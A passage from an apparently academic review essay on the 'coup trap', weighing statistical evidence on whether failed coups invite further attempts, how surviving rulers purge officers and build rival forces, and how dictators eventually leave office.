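If this is right, the danger lasts for many years. But the model only allows the risk to change smoothly in one direction, so it would not capture a brief lull after a failed coup, when the most determined plotters are in prison and the others are frightened.

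Another result in their tables, which they do not discuss, is that attempts soon after the last event were less likely to succeed than attempts after a long quiet period. Successful coups were still more common soon after an event, so the extra attempts must have outweighed the lower success rate. This rests on 144 attempts, of which 61 succeeded, and the earlier events again include coups and mere plots. It is at best a hint that a ruler who has just defeated a coup should expect more attempts, with a lower chance of success.

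Other researchers have looked at coups within a fixed period instead of modelling an effect that fades over time. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by master's students at the London School of Economics, modelled 150 countries from 1980 to 2024 and found that a coup in the past five years was associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher.

### Some countries may simply be coup-prone

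All these results could also arise because some countries are consistently more prone to coups than others. Suppose half of all countries have a 2% chance of a coup attempt every year, the other half have a 20% chance, and past attempts have no effect. Countries that had recently had an attempt would still be more likely to have another, because most of them would be in the 20% group.

In a group of 100 such countries, one of the 50 low-risk countries and ten of the 50 high-risk countries will have an attempt this year, on average. Ten of the eleven countries attacked are therefore high-risk, and their average risk next year is

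(10 × 20% + 1 × 2%) ÷ 11 = 18.4%.

The 89 countries that were not attacked consist of 40 high-risk and 49 low-risk ones, so their average risk is

(40 × 20% + 49 × 2%) ÷ 89 = 10.1%.

An attempt this year has no effect on next year's risk, but it appears to raise that risk from 10% to 18% because it helps to identify which kind of country it happened in. The 8-point gap is close to the 10 points in the students' model, though their model also adjusts for other conditions.

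The risk in this example also appears to fade, because a country that goes long enough without an attempt probably belongs to the low-risk half. The table compares this pattern with the risks implied by Collier and Hoeffler's model.

| Quiet years since the last event | Yearly risk implied by Collier and Hoeffler | Yearly risk in the example, where past attempts have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 18% |
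| 5 | 15% | 16% |
| 10 | 9% | 12% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |

The numbers in the example come fairly close to African data, though they were not chosen to match it. A falling risk is therefore weak evidence that attempts cause further attempts. Collier and Hoeffler reject the rival explanation, that the countries with the most coups have a lasting trait that causes them. In their view, these countries have simply failed to get through the dangerous years that follow each plot. They may be right, but they don't report a model that tests this.

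Countries differ greatly in their risk of coups. When Belkin and Schofer divided their country-years into quarters using an index of coup risk, the safest quarter had seven successful or failed coups, or one every 195 country-years. The riskiest quarter had 198, or one every seven country-years. The index includes recent coups, which exaggerates the contrast, but its other two components usually change slowly.

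A country's record can also understate its risk of a coup. Belkin and Schofer noted in 2003 that there had been no successful coup in Syria or France for more than thirty years, but specialists thought a coup much more likely in Syria. Syria's rulers had avoided one partly by splitting the armed forces into rival bodies, a practice called counterbalancing.

Many accounts of the trap combine both explanations. Brosio (2025), in *The Coup Trap*, for example, writes that conditions such as economic development affect the likelihood of coups, and that coups make further coups more likely. This is plausible, but a ruler who has just defeated a coup would want to know how much each part contributes. If lasting conditions explain everything, the attempt is evidence of the danger he faces but has not changed it.

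### Comparing a country with itself

The usual way to separate the two explanations is to use a model with country fixed effects, which compares each country only with itself at other times. In the example above, a high-risk country has a 20% risk in the year after an attempt and in every other year, so the model would correctly show no after-effect.

Belkin and Schofer's model uses random effects instead. This also lets each country have its own underlying risk, but it assumes that this risk is unrelated to the other variables in the model, including past coups. If some countries have a higher underlying risk, they will have had more coups, so the assumption is false.

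Gassebner and colleagues ran comparisons both within regions and within countries. They worried that researchers could get almost any result by choosing the right control variables, since earlier studies had proposed about a hundred causes of coups. So they used extreme bounds analysis, which reruns a model with many different sets of controls and checks whether a result holds.

The analysis started with the variables that at least a dozen earlier studies had used: income, growth, democracy, whether the country had had a coup attempt before, and the number of months since the last one. It then added, in turn, every possible combination of up to three of 59 other variables. It ran over three million regressions in all, and counted a variable as robust if at least 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on one side of zero.

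With controls for region but not for country, a past coup attempt was statistically significant in 99% of the regressions. On average, it was associated with 1.3 percentage points of extra risk of another attempt each month, which would add up to about 15% over a year if it did not fade. Neither income nor democracy was a robust predictor.

When Gassebner and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, the average effect of ever having had an attempt fell to about zero and was no longer robust. They attribute this to the variable, which can change only once in each country, from "no" to "yes", and never changes in countries that had no attempts.

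The time since the last attempt was a more robust predictor. None of its three components was robust alone, but together they remained significant. In the median regression, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about three times in a million. The average p-value was much higher, at 0.089, so the pattern disappeared with some combinations of controls. The average coefficients were somewhat smaller than in the regional comparison, as one would expect if lasting differences between countries explained part of the trap and something else explained the rest.

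Comparing a country with itself makes the after-effects of an attempt look smaller than they are. Suppose a country had exactly one attempt in ten years, and its timing was random. The year after the attempt was quiet, and the other nine years included one attempt, so the attempt seems to have made the country safer. The error is smaller in longer records. If six attempts fall at random over sixty years, the chance of another in the year after an attempt is 5 in 59, or 8.5%, compared with an overall rate of 10%. Londregan and Poole cite a 1981 paper by the economist Stephen Nickell on biases of this general kind. Because of this bias, the after-effect that remains in the within-country test is stronger evidence than it appears.

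This comparison still does not show that one attempt causes the next. It removes permanent differences between countries, but a war, an economic slump or a split in the army may last for five years and produce several attempts. Gassebner and colleagues found that government crises, strikes and repression were associated with more coups, and they stress that their method establishes only correlation.

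A researcher could learn more by comparing countries after failed attempts with countries after successful ones. Both groups have just had a coup attempt, so the comparison would remove much of the difference between coup-prone countries and safe ones. In the worked example, both groups would have an 18% risk the next year. If real countries had many more attempts after successes than after failures, it would suggest that the trap depends largely on governments falling. Weak states might still have both more successful coups and more attempts, so the researcher would have to adjust for state weakness. The Powell–Thyne file already codes the two outcomes separately.

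### Corazon Aquino's run of failed attempts

Corazon Aquino became president of the Philippines in February 1986, when an army mutiny and huge crowds drove out the dictator Ferdinand Marcos. She then faced at least six plots and attempted coups in under four years.

In July 1986 soldiers loyal to Marcos occupied the Manila Hotel and backed a rival claimant to the presidency. They gave up within two days, and their best-known punishment was a set of push-ups. In January 1987 another group seized a television station. That August Colonel Gregorio Honasan, who had helped lead the mutiny against Marcos, attacked the palace and the military headquarters, and about fifty people died. The authorities captured him in December, but the following April he escaped with his guards from the navy ship where he was held. In December 1989 rebels bombed the palace from the air and occupied part of Manila's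 business district. American jets flew over the city to support the government, and around a hundred people died before the rebels surrendered.

Aquino survived all these attempts. She left office when her term ended in 1992, and Fidel Ramos, a general who had helped defend her, won the election to succeed her.

This looks like a coup trap in which every attempt failed, and there is some evidence that earlier attempts made later ones easier. Lenient punishment made failure less dangerous for plotters, and Honasan's escape left an experienced plotter free to support another attempt. If he had stayed in prison, the 1989 attempt might have been weaker or might not have happened.

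But lasting differences between countries don't explain the timing. Marcos had governed for twenty years without a run of open coup attempts, and the run against Aquino ended after 1990. A more plausible explanation is that the army was split and politicised when Marcos fell. The faction that had rebelled against him was behind several of the attempts against her. That temporary split would have produced a cluster of attempts even if the failures had not encouraged further ones.

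A model that compared the Philippines with itself over time would attribute its cluster of four dangerous years to the after-effects of failed attempts. It would also count the attempts as separate evidence, although the same people were behind several of them. This is a serious limitation of within-country tests, because plotters who fail and stay free are the people one would expect to try again.

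### How countries leave the trap

Latin American countries have escaped the coup trap both by opening up politics and by closing it down. Lehoucq's *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (2026) covers more than 320 coups in eighteen countries between 1900 and 2014, slightly less than half of which removed the president. Lehoucq concludes that the formal and informal rules of political competition determine whether a country falls into the trap.

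Six countries escaped the cycle of repeated attempts. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attacks on their authority and then negotiated elections that their opponents would accept. Rulers in Mexico and Nicaragua also defeated attempts, but they then purged their rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled their civilian opponents, and built long-lasting dictatorships.

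Lehoucq also suggests how instability can sustain itself. His statistical model correctly predicted 80% of successful coups, but it predicted some that never happened. Among these false alarms, he found what he calls an "atmosphere of crisis", a widespread belief that an unpopular president would not last much longer. Plotters exploit this belief. A failed coup could strengthen it by showing that people are willing to attack the president, or weaken it by showing that he can defeat them. Lehoucq doesn't establish which is more common.

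*Breaking Out of the Coup Trap* (Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán, 2014) statistically tested the role of political competition in the same eighteen countries over the twentieth century. Recent military coups raised the risk that a president would be overthrown, but this cycle ended once countries established open political competition. The risk declined over time in countries without such competition, while in competitive systems it stayed stable and was much lower on average.

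This seems to conflict with Gassebner and colleagues, who found that democracy had no robust effect. But they predicted all coup attempts worldwide, whereas Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán studied Latin American presidents who were actually overthrown, so both results could hold. Gassebner and colleagues also found fewer attempts in regions with more democracies, so politics may matter even if a country's own regime type has no clear effect.

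Getting richer may help too, but the evidence is mixed. Collier and Hoeffler found that doubling a country's income reduced the risk of a plot by 14.3%, far less than doubling the time since the last plot did. Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán found no relationship with the level of development. Recessions seem to matter more. Galetovic and Sanhueza, in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, estimated that a recession in the previous year raised the chance of an attempt by 47%, while the level of income had only a weak effect. Slow growth also passed both tests by Gassebner and colleagues. A survivor whose economy is recovering is therefore probably safer than one whose economy is still shrinking, even if both countries are equally poor.

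Conditions outside a country can also interrupt a pattern of repeated attempts. Belkin and Schofer count about 357 attempted coups in the developing world between 1945 and 1985, or nearly nine a year, and 75 between 1986 and 2000, or five a year. Many countries with long histories of coups began having fewer attempts at around the same time, so their histories cannot fully explain how often attempts occurred.

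Powell and Ben Hammou, in Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021), think that foreign governments and international organisations helped cause the fall. After the Cold War they became more likely to punish coups, and the African Union began to sanction coup leaders. Powell and Ben Hammou suggest that these penalties later weakened, and argue that Sudan's officers may therefore have expected mild treatment in 2021. Most international organisations had seemed to ignore Zimbabwe's coup in 2017, and Egypt's General Sisi had suffered no meaningful consequences after removing an elected president in 2013.

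This could explain part of the rise in coups in Africa since 2020. The coups may instead have spread directly from one country to the next, but the evidence that coups spread this way is mixed. Powell and Ben Hammou cite a global study from 1975 and later work on Africa in which coups made coups elsewhere more likely, a Latin American study in which they made coups in neighbouring countries less likely, and a recent global study that found no relationship. They also note that most tests look only about three years ahead. That window would miss the coups that Egypt's 1952 coup probably inspired in Iraq (1958), Yemen (1962) and Libya (1969).

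If foreign penalties restrain plotters, they do so mainly by making success less valuable, not by increasing the punishment for failure. A ruler can punish failed plotters, but he can't stop the next group from noticing that successful plotters abroad have kept power. Gabon's government defeated a coup attempt in January 2019, but soldiers overthrew it in August 2023, five weeks after the coup in Niger.

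## What do rulers change after defeating a coup, and do the changes protect them?

Dictators who defeat a coup usually take more personal control of the army and of senior appointments. They also replace more of their ministers and, less consistently, build new armed forces to rival the regular army. The evidence that rulers make these changes is stronger than the evidence that the changes protect them. The clearest results are for rival armed forces, which make coup attempts less likely to succeed but do not seem to make attempts less frequent.

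### Why a failed coup makes it easier to take power

A dictator cannot sack the head of the army or set up a private guard in secret, so his allies can see a power grab happening and threaten a coup to stop it. Timoneda and colleagues argue that some rulers still take a great deal of power within a few months because this threat is weakest just after a coup has failed.

A failed coup shows the ruler who his enemies are and gives him a strong reason to act, since dictators who lose office by force often end up dead, in prison or in exile. He also learns something about the officers who stayed neutral, because they passed up a chance to join. Insiders who kept out of the plot see how easily another faction could have pushed them aside, so they may accept a stronger ruler if they lose influence but keep their positions. If loyal troops clearly beat the plotters, everyone can see that the ruler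 is stronger than they thought.

Timoneda and colleagues concede that surviving a coup often shows little about the ruler's strength because, as Easton and Siverson pointed out, coups frequently fail through incompetence, poor planning or bad luck. Another objection is that some plotters escape notice. Timoneda and colleagues reply that the ruler can torture captured plotters for names, and that people in hiding cannot organise much in the short term. That is probably true, but people under torture also name innocent people, so the ruler is likely to mistake some loyal people for enemies.

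Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone is their clearest example. On 23 March 1971 soldiers attacked his residence, and the army commander, John Bangura, took charge of the coup and announced it on the radio. Stevens hid while the army split. The army's third-in-command then denounced the coup in a broadcast, and other senior officers arrested Bangura.

Within days Stevens signed a defence pact with Guinea, which sent 200 to 300 troops to guard him. He paid the loyal soldiers about 40,000 leones to accept the foreign troops and give up their own weapons. Less than two weeks after the attack he proposed a new paramilitary force, and within a month he was executive president under a new constitution. Politicians had been debating a republican constitution since the mid-1960s, and the coup gave him the opportunity to introduce one. His new army chief, Joseph Momoh, had passed him intelligence during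 the attempt.

### How much power rulers gain

To find out whether rulers like Stevens were typical, Timoneda and colleagues studied 139 failed coups in a sample of dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They used the personalism score, which combines four indicators of the ruler's control over the security forces and four of his control over the ruling party and senior appointments. In a year without a coup attempt, a dictator's score rises by 0.009 on average. In a year when he defeats one, it rises by 0.06, almost seven times as much.

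In the model, the average score falls slightly from 0.385 three years before a failed coup to 0.366 when it happens. It then rises to 0.497 within two years and levels off in the third. In Iraq, the score rose from 0.521 before the security chief Nadhim Kazzar tried to take power in June 1973 to 0.782 the year after. Under Vladimir Putin, who faced no coup attempt in the 2000s, the score took a decade to rise from 0.541 to 0.606.

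The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* includes a yearly version of the analysis of rulers' whole time in office, which helps to explain why the effect over the whole period is weaker and barely significant. In the models that compare years within the same regime or country, personalism rises by 0.008 or 0.009 a year whether or not there is a coup, and a failed coup adds between 0.046 and 0.063, equal to five to eight years of ordinary growth. A failed coup may therefore mostly give a ruler sooner the power he would have gained gradually if he had lasted long enough.

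The appendix also breaks the score into its parts. Each figure in the table is the estimated change in one indicator in the years after a failed coup, and an asterisk marks changes significant at the 5% level.

| Indicator | Powell–Thyne | Colpus |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes officers for loyalty (scored 0 to 2) | 0.160* | 0.235* |
| Purges officers without trial | 0.076* | 0.160* |
| Controls appointments to high office | 0.124* | 0.099* |
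| Controls the security apparatus personally | 0.098 | 0.087 |
| Creates a new ruling party | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Creates a paramilitary force | 0.037 | 0.067 |
| Has a party committee that only rubber-stamps decisions | 0.057 | 0.016 |
| Controls appointments to the party committee | −0.002 | −0.031 |

Seven of the eight indicators are yes-or-no, so an estimate of 0.076 for purges of officers means they became 7.6 percentage points more likely. Promotion for loyalty is scored from 0 to 2, so its estimates have to be halved for comparison. That gives 0.08 and 0.12, about the same size as the effects on purges and senior appointments, although Timoneda and colleagues call promotion for loyalty the strongest effect. It is still the most statistically reliable of the eight. Rulers mainly change who holds the important jobs, and are less consistent about building new institutions, whether a party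 or a paramilitary force.

### Did the rise begin before the coup?

Some plotters struck because the ruler had already begun taking power from rivals. In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène shared power with a faction led by the army's commander, Tahar Zbiri. In June 1967 Boumédiène stopped convening the ruling council, where Zbiri's faction outnumbered his own, and on 10 December he dismissed or reassigned five of its members. Zbiri's tanks advanced on Algiers four days later, but the gendarmerie and the air force stopped them. Boumédiène then abolished the army's general staff and took command himself.

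The personalism score describes each country on 1 January, and Timoneda and colleagues apply that figure to every month of the year. Boumédiène's actions in 1967, including the dismissals that provoked the coup, therefore first appear in the 1968 score. The flat average trend before failed coups suggests that most rulers were not grabbing power for years beforehand, but it cannot show a grab that began only a few months before the coup.

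Timoneda and colleagues also tested whether personalism was already higher before a failed coup. It is higher by 0.066 one year after a failed coup, which is statistically significant, and by 0.024 one year before, which is not. They conclude that the coup comes first. The pattern is the same at two and three years. However, the estimates are imprecise. If they are roughly independent, none of the three differences between the before and after estimates is large enough to rule out chance.

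The study's placebo tests are more convincing. If a failed coup were merely a pretext for repression, personalism should also rise after failed assassination attempts and at the start of civil wars. Instead, it falls sharply after a failed assassination and then recovers slowly, and it dips slightly when a civil war begins. Assassins are usually outsiders or a handful of insiders, so their failure does not show the ruler which factions are against him. His colleagues also have less to fear from an assassin than from a rival faction trying to replace them all. These results fit the argument about information and show that rulers do not take more power after every violent shock.

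### Can overthrown leaders serve as a comparison?

Coups are more likely when the ruling group is already divided, and those divisions might help a ruler take more power even without a coup attempt. To separate the effect of defeating a coup from the effect of these divisions, Timoneda and colleagues compared rulers who had defeated a coup with leaders who were overthrown by one and had never survived an earlier attempt. They argue that luck helps decide whether a coup succeeds, so both groups should have faced a similar risk of a coup.

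They used a synthetic control, an artificial comparison case made from a weighted average of real ones. Suppose a ruler has a personalism score of 0.35 before a failed coup, and two comparison leaders have scores of 0.30 and 0.50. Weighting the first comparison leader at three-quarters and the second at one-quarter gives an average of 0.35. If their scores a year later are 0.31 and 0.51, the weighted average is 0.36. If the ruler's score is 0.42 by then, the estimated effect is 0.06.

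The test compared 23 leaders who defeated a coup with a synthetic counterpart drawn from a pool of 39 other leaders. A year after the failed coup, the outcome measure was 0.06 higher for the 23 than for their synthetic counterpart, although the two had followed similar trends before the coup attempt.

The result supports the main finding, but the test does not make full use of the role of luck in whether a coup succeeds. Overthrown leaders have no personalism scores after the coup, so their scores must come from before it. The test therefore compares rulers who have just defeated a coup with rulers who would later lose to one. This helps to rule out the possibility that coup-prone rulers are always gaining power quickly. The test cannot separate the effect of the coup's failure from that of the surrounding crisis, because the comparison leaders had not yet reached their own crisis.

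The choice of leaders probably exaggerates the gap too. Rulers who take a lot of power early may be harder to overthrow, so the 39 may include unusually many who had not managed to do so. The 23 survivors also exclude anyone a successful coup removed within three years, and therefore some rulers who tried to take more power and failed.

Two of the ten main regressions also include overthrown leaders, and these give the two largest estimates. Adding those leaders raises the effect by about half with Colpus and roughly doubles it with Powell–Thyne. But the regressions compare each leader only with himself before and after a failed coup, and the added leaders have no "after". They can change the result only through the adjustments for factors such as oil income and military spending, so the higher estimates show sensitivity to those adjustments and add no evidence about failed coups.

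Researchers could make more direct use of the luck in close coups by following countries instead of leaders. They could compare personalism under rulers who narrowly survive a coup with personalism under those who take over when a ruler narrowly falls. Personalism might rise in both groups, since Sudduth found that rulers who come to power in a coup also purge heavily. The comparison would show whether a coup's outcome affects how a country is governed afterwards, but not whether the survivor gained more power than he would have without the coup attempt.

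Sudduth's finding also complicates the three cases that Timoneda and colleagues describe in most detail. Stevens, Boumédiène and Mathieu Kérékou of Benin each defeated a coup less than three years after taking power in one, so they might have purged their rivals anyway. Kérékou's score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 in 1975, the largest jump of the three.

### Ministers and new armed forces

Rulers purge more of their cabinets after a failed coup, replacing an extra 8 to 11 percent of ministers in the following year compared with years without an attempt, according to *The Morning After*, a post on The Journal of Politics Blog in which Laure Bokobza and four co-authors summarize their article. In a cabinet of 25, that is two or three more ministers than usual.

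After a failed coup, powerful ministers are most likely to lose their jobs if they are new or do not belong to the ruler's party, while veterans with minor portfolios are no more likely to lose theirs than in a normal year. This suggests that rulers try to remove people who could harm them, and treat long service as a sign of loyalty.

Oswald and colleagues reproduced these results exactly, then tested them by replacing actual coup attempts with each country's predicted risk of one. Ministers in the same country lost their jobs more often when the predicted risk was higher, but this relationship was no longer significant when the researchers compared years under the same leader. The effect of an actual failed coup holds in both comparisons, which is a good reason to think that the failed coup itself matters, and not only the danger that led to it.

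In one check, the effect of a failed coup was no longer significant when measures of coup-proofing, such as the number of paramilitary units, were added to the model with the most controls. It remained significant in the simpler models. Rulers may add such units because of a failed coup, so controlling for them could hide part of its effect.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym 2025) examines whether failed coups lead to more counterbalancing. Creating a rival force can provoke a coup because it threatens the army's budget and status. Kyzym argues that dictators avoid this by creating one after a failed coup, when the army is least able to retaliate.

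He tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in counterbalancing after a ruler defeats a coup and subtracts the change over the same period among rulers who had not defeated one. He found a statistically significant but moderate increase, and discussed Sierra Leone and Turkey as examples. The article appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2025 and in print in July 2026. The moderate effect is consistent with the table above, where the increase in new paramilitary forces is less clear than the increase in purges or promotions for loyalty.

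### Do rival armed forces protect a ruler?

In *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, Powell (2014) argues that counterbalancing makes coups harder to attempt because rival armed forces take resources away from the regular army and make it harder for soldiers in different units to coordinate. He thinks this also makes the country worse at fighting wars.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, reached a different conclusion using new data on state security forces and sixteen case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist and less because it makes coordination harder. For example, a presidential guard that would lose its privileges under a new government has a reason to fight even if the plotters coordinate perfectly. Her later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*,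 includes cases in Kenya, Morocco and Panama where rival forces affected the outcome.

De Bruin found no sign that counterbalancing deters coup attempts. Interviewed for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she said that it can even provoke them by creating resentment in the armed forces, and that it makes an attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she found a higher risk of an attempt in the year after counterbalancing is introduced.

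Other research has also found that counterbalancing does not prevent coup attempts. One of the researchers behind Gassebner and colleagues' study, who reviewed the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), wrote that his own research had also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups. He wanted to see whether the result on success rates would hold with other measures of counterbalancing. That is a reasonable request, because counting a country's rival forces requires deciding which police and militia units could fight the army.

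Whether a rival force is worth building depends on how long the resentment it causes lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed. Building a rival force raises the chance of an attempt to 6% in the first year, while the force is still too weak to help. After that, the force cuts the success rate to 30%. The table shows how much the result depends on the attempt rate in later years.

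| Situation | Chance of a successful coup in year one | In each later year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new force | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| New force, resentment fades after a year | 3% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| New force, resentment lasts | 3% | 1.8% | 9.8% |

In the last row, the ruler builds an effective force and defeats most coup attempts, but he is still slightly more likely to lose office to a coup than if he had done nothing.

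A ruler who has just defeated a coup may be able to avoid some of the higher coup risk that De Bruin found in the year after rulers create a rival force. The officers who would resist the new force are often in prison, and Guinean soldiers protected Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone while he built his. De Bruin contrasts Stevens, Fidel Castro and Modibo Keita, who managed to build rival forces, with Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who tried and failed. But her estimate is an average for rulers in general. A separate estimate for rulers who had just survived an attempt would show whether a failed coup makes counterbalancing safer, as Kyzym's argument implies.

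Muammar Gaddafi's Libya seems to fit De Bruin's pattern over a longer period. After a failed coup in 1975, he cut the ruling council from twelve members to five, abolished it in 1977, and started appointing officers from his own tribe. An air force unit still tried to overthrow him in 1980, and he needed East German advisers to defeat it. He responded with armed revolutionary committees, several paramilitary units and a special brigade under his son. Another attempt followed in 1993, involving members of a tribe that had been his ally. He survived each attempt and took more power afterwards.

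### Why the success rate might fall without fewer attempts

De Bruin's result is hard to reconcile with the theory in *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk. If the theory is right, the share of coups that succeed measures what plotters think they stand to win and lose, and we can infer little from it about the governments they attack. Capozza uses this to explain why the share stays near one-half even when attempts become much rarer.

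De Bruin found the opposite of what we would expect if a rival force made plotters wait longer for a good opportunity. In that case, attempts would become rarer but succeed as often as before.

Both could be right if the new force also makes officers less willing to accept their present situation. An officer who values winning at 10, losing at −10 and his present situation at 0 will act only if he has at least a 50% chance of success. If a new presidential guard takes his budget and his promotion, and he now values his present situation at −4, he will act at 30%. There would then be more attempts than the force alone would suggest, and fewer of them would succeed. A ruler could also benefit from compensating the army for the rival force, as Stevens did when he paid his loyal soldiers.

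### Parties and legislatures

A ruler can also try to give his allies less reason to overthrow him. Many scholars think ruling parties and legislatures do this by letting senior figures meet regularly, monitor the dictator and influence his decisions. In China under Deng Xiaoping, for example, the Communist Party's top committee began to meet weekly, and from 1987 the full Politburo met monthly.

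This should help only against plotters who want to keep the regime. In *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, Kim and Sudduth distinguish reshuffling coups, in which members of the ruling group replace the leader, from regime-change coups, which replace the whole group. A junior officer with no prospect of joining the ruling group gains nothing from a party committee he can't sit on, and may resent the people who can. A party can also bring supporters onto the streets against a coup. Kim and Sudduth expected these opposing effects to cancel out.

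The test covered 118 authoritarian countries from 1946 to 2010. In a typical year, the chance of a reshuffling attempt was 3.9% without a ruling party and 1.9% with one. Regime-change attempts were not significantly rarer in countries with a party or a legislature. These made up 193 of the 310 attempts, so parties seem to help against well under half of the coup attempts dictators face.

The test does not really support the further claim that parties have a negligible effect on regime-change coups. It counts an effect as meaningful only if it would cut the yearly chance of such a coup by at least 3.4 percentage points. The average chance is only 4.2%, so even halving the risk would count as negligible. The main estimate for parties is compatible with anything from a 45% fall in the odds of a regime-change coup to a 20% rise. It is reasonable to conclude that parties work better against insiders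 than against outsiders, but not that they are useless against outsiders.

Ruling parties in general were associated with a fall of about 48% in the odds of a reshuffling coup, compared with about 76% for parties whose leading committee can disagree with the dictator. Legislatures without opposition members were also associated with a large fall, while those with opposition members had no significant effect. Kim and Sudduth take this as support for their argument that insiders refrain from coups when they have another way to restrain the ruler.

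A ruler who has just defeated a coup by his own colleagues could best reassure them with institutions that limit his power, but the failed coup also gives him a chance to remove those limits. Kérékou founded a new ruling party ten months after the failed coup against him and made himself its head. Dictators in general become somewhat more likely to create a party after a failed coup, though the evidence is weak. They are not clearly more likely to reduce the party's committee to a rubber stamp.

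These comparisons cannot show that the parties caused the difference. Kim and Sudduth point out that dictators may create parties when they feel threatened, which would make parties look less useful than they are. But a ruler may tolerate an independent committee because his colleagues are already loyal, which would make the committee look more useful than it is.

### Selective and indiscriminate purges

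Capozza's model also explains why some purges might protect a ruler and others might not. People who have not taken sides in a coup know that the winners will punish the losers, so they hurry to join whichever side looks likely to win. Plotters with a reputation for cruelty can therefore attract support from people who fear being on the wrong side, but if they are too cruel, nobody wants them to win. Capozza concludes that terror protects regimes when it is selective but topples them when it is indiscriminate.

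The officer's calculation above helps to show why. As long as loyal officers are safe, tripling the punishment for failed plotters raises the chance of success he needs before joining a coup from 50% to 75%. But if the ruler also purges loyal officers, so that each has a 40% chance of the same punishment, staying loyal is worth −12 and the officer needs only a 45% chance of success. He is now more willing to plot than he was under the milder punishment, because loyalty no longer keeps him safe.

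The cabinet data suggest that dictators are mostly selective in dealing with ministers, choosing targets partly by how dangerous they could be and not only by what they did. Kérékou had his popular interior minister, Michel Aikpe, shot five months after the failed coup. The official story was that Aikpe had been having an affair with Kérékou's wife, but Kérékou feared that Aikpe's faction of officers might try to overthrow him. A purge like this removes a rival, but it also shows other powerful ministers that staying out of a plot may not save them. Ministers who have served for a long time or belong to the ruler's party are safer, which gives them some reason to stay loyal.

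Purges in the army and the ruling party are often less selective, and they do not always bring the ruler down. Mengistu Haile Mariam purged Ethiopia's ruling military council on a large scale in 1976 and 1977 after a failed coup, and stayed in power until 1991. Baturo and Olar's finding that dismissals raise a dictator's risk of removal is closer to Capozza's prediction, but they did not separate dismissals of suspected plotters from the rest. To test the prediction, researchers would need to know which victims of each purge had taken part in the coup, and that information usually comes mainly from the ruler who purged them.

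## How do leaders who survived a coup attempt eventually lose power?

The studies discussed here do not report how leaders who defeated a coup later lost power. Among dictators in general, more than half leave through an election, a handover, illness or natural death. Coups remove more of the rest than revolts, foreign armies and assassins combined. Leaders who have survived a coup attempt may lose power in different ways, because some of the steps a ruler takes to prevent another coup can make civil war more likely.

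### How dictators leave office

Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, recorded what happened to the 773 people who took control of a non-democratic government between 1950 and 2016 and held it for at least a week.

| Way out | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Election, handover or other voluntary resignation | 378 | 48.9% |
| Coup that replaced the leader but kept the regime | 83 | 10.7% |
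| Coup that replaced the regime | 66 | 8.5% |
| Natural death | 53 | 6.9% |
| Popular protest | 31 | 4.0% |
| Rebellion | 28 | 3.6% |
| Foreign overthrow | 24 | 3.1% |
| Assassination | 19 | 2.5% |
| Legal removal, such as impeachment | 19 | 2.5% |
| Resignation through ill health | 8 | 1.0% |
| Still in office (the remainder) | 64 | 8.3% |

Coups account for 149 of the 270 forced exits, or 55%. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, reports a similar pattern in Archigos, a dataset of national leaders that also covers democracies. Coups caused more than half of its 500-plus irregular exits, and over five times as many as rebellions did.

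The label "voluntary" is loose for the first row. The row includes Kenneth Kaunda, who lost an election the year after soldiers tried to overthrow him, and Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay, whom the army drove out in 1989. A second coding, printed beside Sudduth and Bell's own, records Stroessner's exit as a military coup. The row also includes many of the 93 leaders whom Sudduth and Bell class as placeholders, meaning that they filled a gap between two real rulers. Even if all 93 had resigned voluntarily, resignations would still make up 42% of the other 680 cases.

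### Working out the figures for survivors

A researcher could produce the missing figures by joining two existing datasets. The coup dataset from Powell and Thyne (2011) gives the country, date and outcome of each attempt, and Archigos gives the dates each leader took and lost power and how he lost it. The researcher would identify the leader in office on the day of each failed attempt, then record when and how he left. Each leader should count once, from the first attempt he defeated, and be compared with leaders who had been in office equally long without defeating one.

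Archigos and Powell and Thyne's coup data must be combined carefully because they can differ on who was in power. In February 1964, soldiers in Gabon installed Jean-Hilaire Aubame as president, and within three days French troops had restored Léon M'ba. Powell notes that Archigos treats Aubame's fall as a foreign removal. Under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, though, the coup failed and M'ba survived it. A researcher who took the first end date after the attempt would record M'ba as overthrown, when he actually died in office in 1967.

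The sample would also be small. Timoneda and colleagues had only 139 failed coups to study, and some rulers defeated more than one. If survivors fell to rebellions as often as other dictators, there would be about five cases at most. A researcher could probably tell whether survivors are more likely than other dictators to fall to a coup, but not whether they are more likely to fall to rebels.

The share of leaders who lose power in each way can be misleading on its own. Suppose a dictator has a 4% chance each year of losing power to a coup, a 3% chance of losing it to a revolt or civil war, and a 3% chance of leaving peacefully or dying. Coups will end 40% of such reigns, and revolts 30%. If he defeats a coup and his purge halves the coup risk to 2%, coups will end 25% of reigns and revolts 37.5%. Revolts would then seem to be a greater threat to leaders who survived a coup, although the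 yearly risk of losing power to one is still 3%.

Sudduth and Bell's statistical model avoids this problem. For each of 3,613 leader-years (one leader in one year), it jointly estimates the chances that the leader stays in office or leaves by one of five routes. Adding a variable for whether the leader had already survived a coup attempt would make it a test of how survivors lose power.

### The way in and the way out

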